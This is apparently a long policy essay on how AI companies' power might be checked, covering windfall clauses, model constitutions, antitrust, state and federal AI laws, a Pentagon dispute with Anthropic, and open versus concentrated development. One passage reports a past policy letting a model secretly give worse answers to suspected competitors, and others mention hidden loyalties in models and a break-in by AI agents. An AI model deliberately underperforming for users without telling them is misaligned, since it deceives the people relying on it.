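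Investors and suppliers expect Anthropic to grow. Zinner reports that it has signed contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. Suppliers can sue Anthropic for not paying, but nobody can sue it for ending its 14-day experiment. The share sale brought in about $117 billion after fees, on top of the roughly $131 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic already had. Anthropic can therefore afford a short delay, but a long one would make the contracts hard to honour.

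### Promises to share extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI developers sign a contract to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world economic output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

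If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $200 billion, more than almost any company has ever made, would owe $1 billion. With profits of $3 trillion, it would owe $9 billion on the part below $1 trillion and $400 billion on the rest. O'Keefe and colleagues thought companies might agree to this early on, because they would probably never have to pay. But a company that did owe the money could by then be rich enough to fight the contract for years or persuade a government to cancel it.

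OpenAI's history gives some reason to worry. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the caps going to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring abolished the caps when very large profits had begun to look possible. The nonprofit instead received its 26% stake and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It will get more than it would have under the caps if OpenAI does fairly well, but probably much less if OpenAI becomes as valuable as the caps were designed for.

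Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. At $83 a share, they were worth around $70 billion. Shares already in a fund are harder to take back than a promise about future profits, such as a windfall clause. But giving money away does not limit what a company can do with its models, and whoever decides where the money goes gains influence over the recipients. A windfall clause addresses the poverty that Drago and Laine fear but does little about domination.

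### Teaching models to refuse

Developers can also train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave. The constitution tells Claude not to help any person or group gain extreme and illegitimate power over society, even if Anthropic asks. In reasoning that resembles La Boétie's, it says that if AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, Claude should refuse unjust orders as some of those people would have.

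Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by how someone is acquiring it, whether elections, courts or a free press can still check it, and whether the person is acting openly. A company that wins customers with a better product easily passes these tests, while an executive who asks Claude to build a hidden loyalty to him into the army's software fails all three. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, says that AI should not be used to erode people's participation in civic life.

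Such a rule could stop an employee, a customer or a thief with a copy of the model. It would be much weaker against the leaders of the company that trained the model, who could train another without the rule. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-purpose models but not every specialised one. It also tells Claude to object openly and not to sabotage Anthropic's attempts to correct or retrain it. That is a sensible precaution while nobody can be sure a model's judgement is sound, but it means a determined company could retrain its model not to object. The rule would restrain a developer more if outsiders could inspect every model the company used internally, and if retraining one needed the approval of many people, some of whom might refuse.

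### The companies' case and the critics' reply

Amodei has acknowledged the problem more openly than most executives. In a television interview in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered that no one had. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he listed AI companies among the actors that might misuse AI to seize power.

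He and other executives who favour self-restraint defend it partly on the grounds that a company can change its rules in a week, while a law may take years and be out of date when it passes. Companies also understand their models better than legislators do, and what one company tries voluntarily can become a standard for all. The leading developers had been publishing safety policies for two years before California made them compulsory. And if the most cautious company withdrew from the race, the others would carry on.

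Critics reply that the people making this argument also decide how much restraint is enough. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that people in Silicon Valley "really think that what they’re doing is for the good of humanity", and that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. On Pettit's view, a company that passed this test would still dominate people. Voluntary rules can also make legislators feel they don't need to act.

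Self-restraint has some value even though the critics are right about who holds the power. A delayed release protects people even if no one could have forced the company to delay, and some of these arrangements would be hard for a company to undo alone. OpenAI's conditions are the best example, because two state governments helped write them and can object if OpenAI abandons them. Amodei himself wants legislation to bind the whole industry. Fan and Nguyen, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, propose that the law require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on their boards. A company could not abolish such a committee, though it would probably still choose the members.

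## Can governments check AI companies without capture or abuse?

A safety committee required by law would be harder to abolish than one a company set up voluntarily, but a government must first be willing to pass that law. It may depend too heavily on AI companies' investment or products to restrain them. If it does gain the power to restrain them, it may use that power to punish companies it dislikes.

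### Why governments hesitate

The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why business has influence in any market economy, even without lobbying. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear, but the government cannot order companies to invest, so it has to offer policies they like. Lindblom later compared the market to a prison because reforms that reduce profits are punished by a fall in investment, which nobody has to organise. The sociologist Fred Block argued, also in 1977, that officials protect business confidence because their tax revenue and popularity depend on it, whatever they think of businesspeople. He expected officials to have more freedom in wars and depressions, when investors' confidence matters less.

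Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested this argument with a formal model in 1988 and found it only partly right. Suppose shareholders can take $100 out of a company now, or reinvest it and take out $110 next year. A permanent 30% tax on what they take out leaves them $70 now or $77 next year, so waiting still earns them 10%. But if they expect the tax to begin next year, they can have $100 now or $77 later, so they will take the money now. In the model, a government can tax shareholders heavily without losing investment once the tax is in place, but the expectation of a new tax lowers investment. Safety rules are different because they can raise the cost of the investment itself. Even so, the model suggests that a long threat of regulation may discourage investors more than a settled rule.

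Structural power is another explanation for why companies spend so little on politics. American Affairs' *Corporate Power Beyond Lobbying* gives the example of the 2008 bank rescues. Banks had lobbied for years over the rules they worked under, but governments and central banks designed most of the rescues themselves, often against the wishes of individual banks that wanted only temporary loans. The essay suggests that the banks would have been rescued even if bankers had not lobbied during the crisis, because the whole economy depended on the banks.

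### How much the economy depends on data centres

AI companies would have similar power if the American economy could not grow without them, but in 2025 it seems to have depended on them less than one calculation suggested. The economist Jason Furman calculated that without data centres and information technology, growth in the first half of that year would have been only 0.1% at an annual rate (Lichtenberg, 2025). His calculation did not subtract imported equipment, which adds nothing to American GDP. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the contribution to growth was smaller once they took imports into account.

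A year later, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), Furman estimated how the economy would have performed without the boom. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which allows interest rates and other spending to adjust. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports accounted for about three-quarters of it. He estimated that the construction had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points.

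Rising share prices had added as much to GDP as the construction had, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the two had raised GDP by about 0.6%. If both booms ended, growth in Furman's simulation would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point the year after, which is well short of a recession. He warns that this is just one model. It also simulates a complete collapse, whereas a law requiring safety tests would probably slow growth far less.

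The dependence may grow. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that American data centres will require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year and a larger share than the railway or motorway booms took. Five of the largest technology companies were on course to spend more on investment in 2026 than their operations brought in, so more of the money now comes from lenders. If those loans spread widely enough, governments might rescue AI companies for the same reason they rescued banks.

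For now, these figures suggest that the United States could afford to regulate AI. But structural power depends on what officials believe, and a president who remembers the 2025 figure may be more cautious than the 2026 estimate justifies. Many officials also fear that regulation would let China take the lead. According to Lawfare, this was the loudest public objection to a draft order on AI that the White House considered in May 2026.

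Structural power is hard to distinguish from other reasons for government inaction. President Trump abandoned that draft shortly before he was due to sign it, and a source told Lawfare that he "just hates regulation". His economic adviser Kevin Hassett had suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves medicines. That idea met resistance from the technology industry and from others in the White House, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Ideology, lobbying and fear of losing investment were all reasons not to regulate, so we cannot tell from this episode which mattered most.

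### Governments as customers

A government can also depend on a company's services. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites a warning by Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, that governments buy surveillance and security systems from the companies they are supposed to regulate. Officials may not want to reveal how they use these systems, and trade-secret law protects the supplier, so citizens learn little from either. In 2021, a senior executive of the software company Palantir said the company aimed to become the American government's "central operating system".

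A supplier's power over a government depends on how easily the government could replace it. A ministry that uses a chatbot to draft letters can change to another one in a week, but an army that has built its intelligence analysis around one company's software cannot switch that quickly, and it might need the company's help even to investigate the company. Governments could reduce this dependence by buying from several suppliers and keeping their data in a format that any of them can use.

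### What existing laws can do

Governments already have several ways to restrain AI companies, but few of them could keep a dangerous model off the market.

| Law | Who enforces it | Heaviest sanction | Can it block a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US antitrust law on monopolies | Courts, after a government or private lawsuit | Break-up | No, its concern is harm to competition |
| EU Digital Markets Act | European Commission | Fines of 10% of worldwide revenue, 20% for repeat offences; break-up in extreme cases | No |
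| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | European Commission | Fines of 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission | Orders to change practices, and fines for breaking them | Only if selling it is unfair or deceptive |

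Antitrust is the oldest and slowest of these checks. The US government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. A year later he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive contracts for Chrome, its search engine and its Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He held back partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

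The Google search case took nearly five years to produce a remedy, and ChatGPT was released partway through. In April 2025 another federal judge found that Google had illegally monopolised parts of online advertising technology, but the government lost its case against Meta later that year. The Google cases could stop the company from using its older businesses to shut out other chatbots. Such cases would do little to check an AI company that became powerful by building a better product, because American law does not forbid a monopoly won that way. But a government would find it hard to abuse this procedure, because it must prove its case in public and the company can appeal.

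### Europe's rules and American pressure

The EU's Digital Markets Act avoids some of this delay. It sets out in advance what the largest platforms may not do, such as ranking their own services above competitors', so the European Commission doesn't have to prove each time that a company has a monopoly. Legislators wrote the list of covered services before ChatGPT appeared. The list has no separate category for chatbots, although the Commission might be able to treat some of them as virtual assistants.

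In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act. Apple's fine was about 0.15% of its yearly revenue, although the law allows up to 10%. In September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law, and Trump threatened trade retaliation. In December the US trade representative named European companies that might face restrictions in return, including Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed Europe's platform rules, from entering the United States. A large company can therefore use its own government's power against a foreign regulator, which makes the regulator's independence less useful.

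Europe's AI Act is the broadest law on AI. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to document how they trained them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only in August 2026. In May negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone separate rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery until August 2028.

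The delay was partly practical, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The Commission also wanted to make European companies more competitive, much as Lindblom would have predicted. But the postponement did not remove the duties on developers of the most powerful models, and those duties matter more for the largest AI companies.

### State laws and Washington

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Its maximum penalty is $1 million, which OpenAI and Anthropic together would earn in about five minutes at the rate Benjamin Todd reported for July. By the reasoning in Shapira and Zingales's study of DuPont, such a fine would not deter a company from hiding something valuable. Publicity might deter it, because a proven violation could alarm customers, investors and other regulators.

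New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The version the legislature first passed would also have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, leaving companies to decide whether a model was safe enough to release. The changes also reduced the fines and brought the law closer to California's.

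Even these modest laws have powerful opponents in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. A president cannot repeal state laws by himself, and Congress has not passed a law overriding them.

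The case for a single national law is reasonable, since a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state and a dangerous model released in Texas could harm people in New York. But a national law that cancelled state rules without replacing them would leave the public with less protection. Overriding California's and New York's laws early would also deprive Congress of evidence about how companies respond to disclosure rules.

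### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, has tried to use older powers to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

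The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, possibly including one that advertises safeguards it does not have. It could therefore enforce some promises that shareholders have little reason to enforce. But a company might respond by promising less, and the FTC could do little about a danger that the company had disclosed honestly.

The FTC's own independence is also in question. Congress designed it as a commission with members from both parties, whom a president could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025 because of their politics. The FTC's investigation may be justified, but companies have more reason to suspect a political motive now that the president has removed the members most likely to object.

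### The withdrawal of two models

Those suspicions were already strong because of the government's actions in June. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government test their most capable models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. The order explicitly forbids mandatory licensing, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order.

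Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, perhaps because a company that serves the public online cannot easily tell which users are foreign. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which had predicted that the voluntary programme would be compulsory in practice.

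The government cited security, which was a serious reason to act. Anthropic itself had restricted an earlier Mythos model in April because of its hacking ability. A model that can find flaws in banks' or hospitals' software could do great harm within days, whereas an ordinary regulation takes months. The government also has reason to keep some of its tests secret, since a published list of the most dangerous abilities could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass.

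The government can publish its rules for testing AI models while keeping the tests themselves secret. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had not published its testing framework, so the public did not know which models the framework covered or who could see it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The law firm Paul, Weiss observes that the benchmarks that determine whether a model is covered may stay classified permanently. A developer cannot reliably follow rules it has not seen, or show that the government's more lenient treatment of a competitor is unfair.

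Legal scholars disagree about whether the order is a good start. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it relies on broad presidential discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and the courts. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, sees it as the basis of a workable system whose main fault is that it is not mandatory. These views are compatible, because a mandatory system would give companies a clearer duty and require the government to define it. Some people in the industry reached a similar conclusion and began to miss the Biden administration's approach, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

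### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had been in conflict with the government since early 2026. It supplied Claude to the military but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic would not agree, Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The government normally reserves that label for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. The label threatened Anthropic's business with other military contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

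The Pentagon's argument was partly about democracy. Voters choose the president and Congress, who decide how the armed forces may act, and nobody elected Anthropic's executives. A supplier that could withhold its product in the middle of an operation would also have dangerous power over the state. Anthropic could answer that the law on surveillance had not kept up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of someone from data that is legal to buy. It could also answer that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own.

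The Pentagon could have ended the dispute by choosing another supplier, and OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours. The supply-chain label went further by punishing Anthropic for refusing. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge.

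The dispute is evidence against a simple theory of structural power, because the government attacked the company even though the military relied on Claude enough to need up to six months to replace it. It also supports Ducci and Miller's worry that politicians can capture firms. No public evidence shows that the export controls in June were a further punishment. But because the government acted without published criteria, it could not easily prove otherwise, and other companies may have concluded that it was safer to agree to the next request.

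### Anthropic's proposals

Dario Amodei has argued for more government power over companies like his. In June he proposed going beyond Trump's order and making tests mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September six companies, including Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

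A confidential bill that Anthropic drafted became public in October. It would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, welcomes a test that a court could enforce but warns that companies tend to propose standards they can already meet. He expects the definitions to matter more than the thresholds for deaths and damage. If "imminent" meant within days, for example, a judge might have to allow a model that would help someone build a weapon over the following year.

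Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
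- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access an employee has.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- The law would limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Stanton reports that Amodei wants any body with the power to block models to follow a clear administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He has a personal reason to insist on this after what happened to Anthropic in June.

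### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan regulatory capture. He argued that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while companies making many small, specialised models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September, he had asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

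Amodei's principles are for frontier models. If the rules covered every model, the objection about costs would be strong, as Stigler's and Peltzman's work on regulation suggests. California already spares smaller developers its heaviest duties, and a national law could likewise exempt small models, such as one a hospital has adapted to summarise patients' notes. But a small model that anyone can download and alter may also be dangerous, as VandeHei and Allen note, so legislators would have to choose between protecting small developers and covering every risk.

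Some of Amodei's proposals would hurt Anthropic. The waiting period would most burden developers that, like Anthropic, already rely heavily on AI to build their next models. Self-interest is easier to suspect in his demands for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for action against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model. Both measures might improve security, but they would also slow Anthropic's competitors. A limit on the industry's pace could likewise protect whichever company was ahead when the limit began.

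Sacks's question about permission is easier to answer, because a company that slows down alone cannot make its competitors do the same. Congress could also accept the plan's waiting period and reject the restrictions that mainly help incumbents.

Congress may soon have a chance to regulate AI companies. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump would veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate because they have seen how their inaction hurt them.

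### Rules that answer both fears

People who fear corporate capture and people who fear the state often want opposite things, but they could agree on how a regulator should work, starting with published rules. An agency could keep its exact test questions secret while publishing which models it covers, what kinds of danger it tests for, how it makes decisions and how long it may take. Companies would know what they had to do, and journalists could notice if a politically connected company received an exemption. The agency could also disclose its meetings with companies and the changes they requested, making it easier to detect the methods of influence that Birhane and colleagues list.

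The agency would need enough staff to form its own judgement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which a federal body must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and a developer may go ahead if the evaluation misses its deadline. A company could then benefit from a slow evaluation, and its lobbyists could weaken the rule by keeping the agency's budget small. The institute also suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Private testers who depended on developers for work might become lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

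Independence from the president is harder to secure. Congress can give an agency's leaders fixed terms, require that they come from more than one party and forbid ministers to direct individual decisions. The dismissals at the FTC suggest that these protections do little unless the courts enforce them. An agency that answered to nobody would be no better, so its leaders should still have to explain their decisions to Congress in public.

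Court review would protect companies from an agency that had lost its independence. Anthropic's draft bill would make the government persuade a judge before blocking a model. In an emergency, a law could let the agency act first, but its order would lapse after perhaps a week unless a judge extended it. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days in June without a court hearing. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, but they often defer to the government on national security. Letting a lawyer with a security clearance argue the company's side would help.

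American law has a precedent for this in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor had to go to court quickly and prove that a film was unprotected, rather than leave the distributor to sue. Nobody knows whether the courts will treat the numbers that make up an AI model as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. Such protections would restrain a president who wanted to suppress a chatbot for its political answers. They might also delay action against a dangerous model, so the agency needs a short-term emergency power.

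Limits on staff moves between regulators and companies would address the kind of influence that Robert Rubin's job at Citigroup illustrates. American law already stops senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year or more, but it generally lets them work for a company they regulated and advise it privately. A two-year ban on such jobs would be stronger, but it would discourage some of the few people who understand frontier models from joining the government, so the agency would have to pay well and perhaps support former staff during the ban.

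The same principle should apply to people who come from the industry. In 2025 the White House waived conflict-of-interest rules for Sacks, a venture capitalist, so he could advise on AI while still holding some investments in the field. Regulators who come from an AI company should sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer for several years. Without such rules, the public could not tell whether a decision, lenient or harsh, was a favour to somebody.

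## Would spreading advanced AI among more actors protect democracy?

A government would need fewer safeguards against AI companies if none of them were powerful enough to threaten it. Antimonopolists would try to achieve this by adding competitors. Adding competitors carries little risk for most products, since ten steel companies are no more dangerous than one. But each extra company that can build a very capable AI model might misuse it, lose it to thieves or release it too early to beat a rival.

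### How concentrated AI is

Nvidia supplied about three-fifths of AI computing power in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Its share of chip sales by value is higher, probably because its chips are expensive. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

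The leading developers do not always own the computers they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both rented nearly all of them. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that about $400 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments are for computing on Google's chips. Google therefore competes with Anthropic and also supplies computing that Anthropic cannot do without.

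The five developers with the most computing capacity probably used less than half of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Their share could grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% of the total and quadrupled their capacity every year while world capacity tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

A lead in model capability does not last long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a public closed model had first reached each open-weight model's test score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

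Other measures put open-weight models further behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and in October Barry found a longer lag in hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers may have trained their models on material resembling the public questions, in which case the four-to-six-month estimate would be too short.

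### What concentrates AI and what disperses it

Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and the cost is the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion. This favours large companies, but Rose Hadshar and her co-authors point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that it need not leave only one. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) If customers will together pay more than twice what a model costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make money.

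Price competition can undo this. Suppose training a model costs $5 billion and customers would pay $20 billion on top of the cost of running it. Four companies sharing that revenue equally could break even. If they undercut one another until that $20 billion fell to $8 billion, only one could cover its training costs. Customers gain from a price war, but it may leave them with fewer developers to choose from.

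Scarce chips also favour the companies with the most money. The price of renting chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing that year. AI that speeds up AI research could also widen the gap in capability, even if imitators stay the same number of months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months. Closed models can therefore complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If faster research cut the doubling time to two months and the lag stayed the same, they could complete tasks 4.6 times as long.

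Imitation is the strongest force spreading advanced AI among more actors. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American models at agentic tasks and cost about half as much to run, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained it on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the best open-weight models could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

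OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have responded by starting to share information with each other about attempts to copy their models, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April. This protects both their investment in research and their lead.

### More holders, more chances of misuse

Spreading dangerous models among more organisations raises the chance that at least one will cause a disaster, just as adding people to a plot raises the chance that someone will reveal it. If each organisation has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, the annual chance of at least one disaster is about 5% with five organisations and 63% with 100. Real organisations are not equally careful, and a race might make all of them less careful.

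Open weights make a model available to anyone who can run it, including people who remove its safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment, published in October, in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models did.

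Defenders can use the same open-weight models as attackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after American models had refused to help (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The argument for open weights is even weaker for threats that can't be fixed quickly. A software company can release a fix within days, but nobody can immunize people against a new virus that fast.

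The main ways of organising AI development expose a society to different dangers:

| Arrangement | How it might protect democracy | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One government-led project | No race among its members, and fewer places to guard | A small group controls the best AI, with the state behind it |
| A few regulated companies | Companies can expose one another, and inspectors can watch them all | The companies capture the regulator, or a president bullies them |
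| Many companies | No company can easily dictate terms | Faster racing, and more chances of misuse or theft |
| Open weights | Nobody can withdraw the model or secretly change it | Nobody can recall it either |
| Publicly owned computing | Researchers can study AI without a company's permission | It is too small to matter, or officials favour research that suits them |

### One Western project or several

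Hadshar and her co-authors asked what would happen if Western countries merged their AGI development into one project. Western companies would no longer race one another. But the benefit might be modest, since governments could regulate the race without a merger, and competing companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and to look safer than their rivals.

Pooling Western chips in one project could help or hurt the United States in a race with China. It might lengthen the American lead, which would let the project slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or trying harder to steal the project's models. The project would have fewer computer systems to defend, but each would be a more valuable target.

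The effect on power is easier to predict. A single project would have no rival with the expertise to expose its misconduct or find a hidden loyalty in its models. It would also have little reason to sell its best models. Companies sell theirs because a competitor otherwise would, which gives everyone else access to powerful AI. A president can also work more closely with one project than with five, so the project and the government would be less independent of each other.

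A charter could require a centralised project to share its models and stay out of politics. Forethought answers that a monopoly could drop such rules, whereas a company that stopped selling good products would lose its customers. Hadshar and her co-authors conclude that centralising is probably harmful on balance, but they are very unsure. They think the design of the project or projects matters more than the number.

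Their conclusion depends on how they rank the dangers. They estimate a less than 10% risk of catastrophe from AI that does not do what people intend, which is lower than many others estimate. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might prefer a single cautious project, because each additional project is another chance to build a system nobody can control.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports part of their argument. Because there were several AI companies, one could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon could also turn to another. Having several companies therefore checks a government only if more than one of them will refuse its terms.

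Some arrangements fall between one project and several. A law could make the leading developer sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grew tenfold each year, competitors would stay within about a year of the leader. Several countries could also own a project together. Forethought has discussed Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model. The United States began with most of Intelsat's votes and later accepted a smaller share.

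### The case for openness

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski objects to a few companies deciding who may work with the most capable models. He recalls an Anthropic policy that allowed its model to give worse answers, without telling them, to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski was troubled by the company's assumption that the decision was its to make.

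Konwinski also thinks openness makes technology safer, because medicine and aviation improved when outsiders could find mistakes. This is persuasive for flaws in how a model behaves, which more researchers would find sooner, but less so for a model's ability to help make a weapon, because one bad user can do more harm than many good ones can repair. He rejects "openness at all costs". He wants governments and philanthropists to pay for a research commons with its own large computers, and accepts that it could not match the biggest companies' budgets.

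Allison Stanger proposes a similar scheme in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, September 2026). People would have to prove their identity before using the most dangerous capabilities, and the rest would be open to all. Users could take their accumulated history with them when they changed providers, as they can with a phone number. Public libraries and similar bodies would run small AI systems trained on local records. Each system would have a limit on its computing power and a fixed term that a local board would have to renew.

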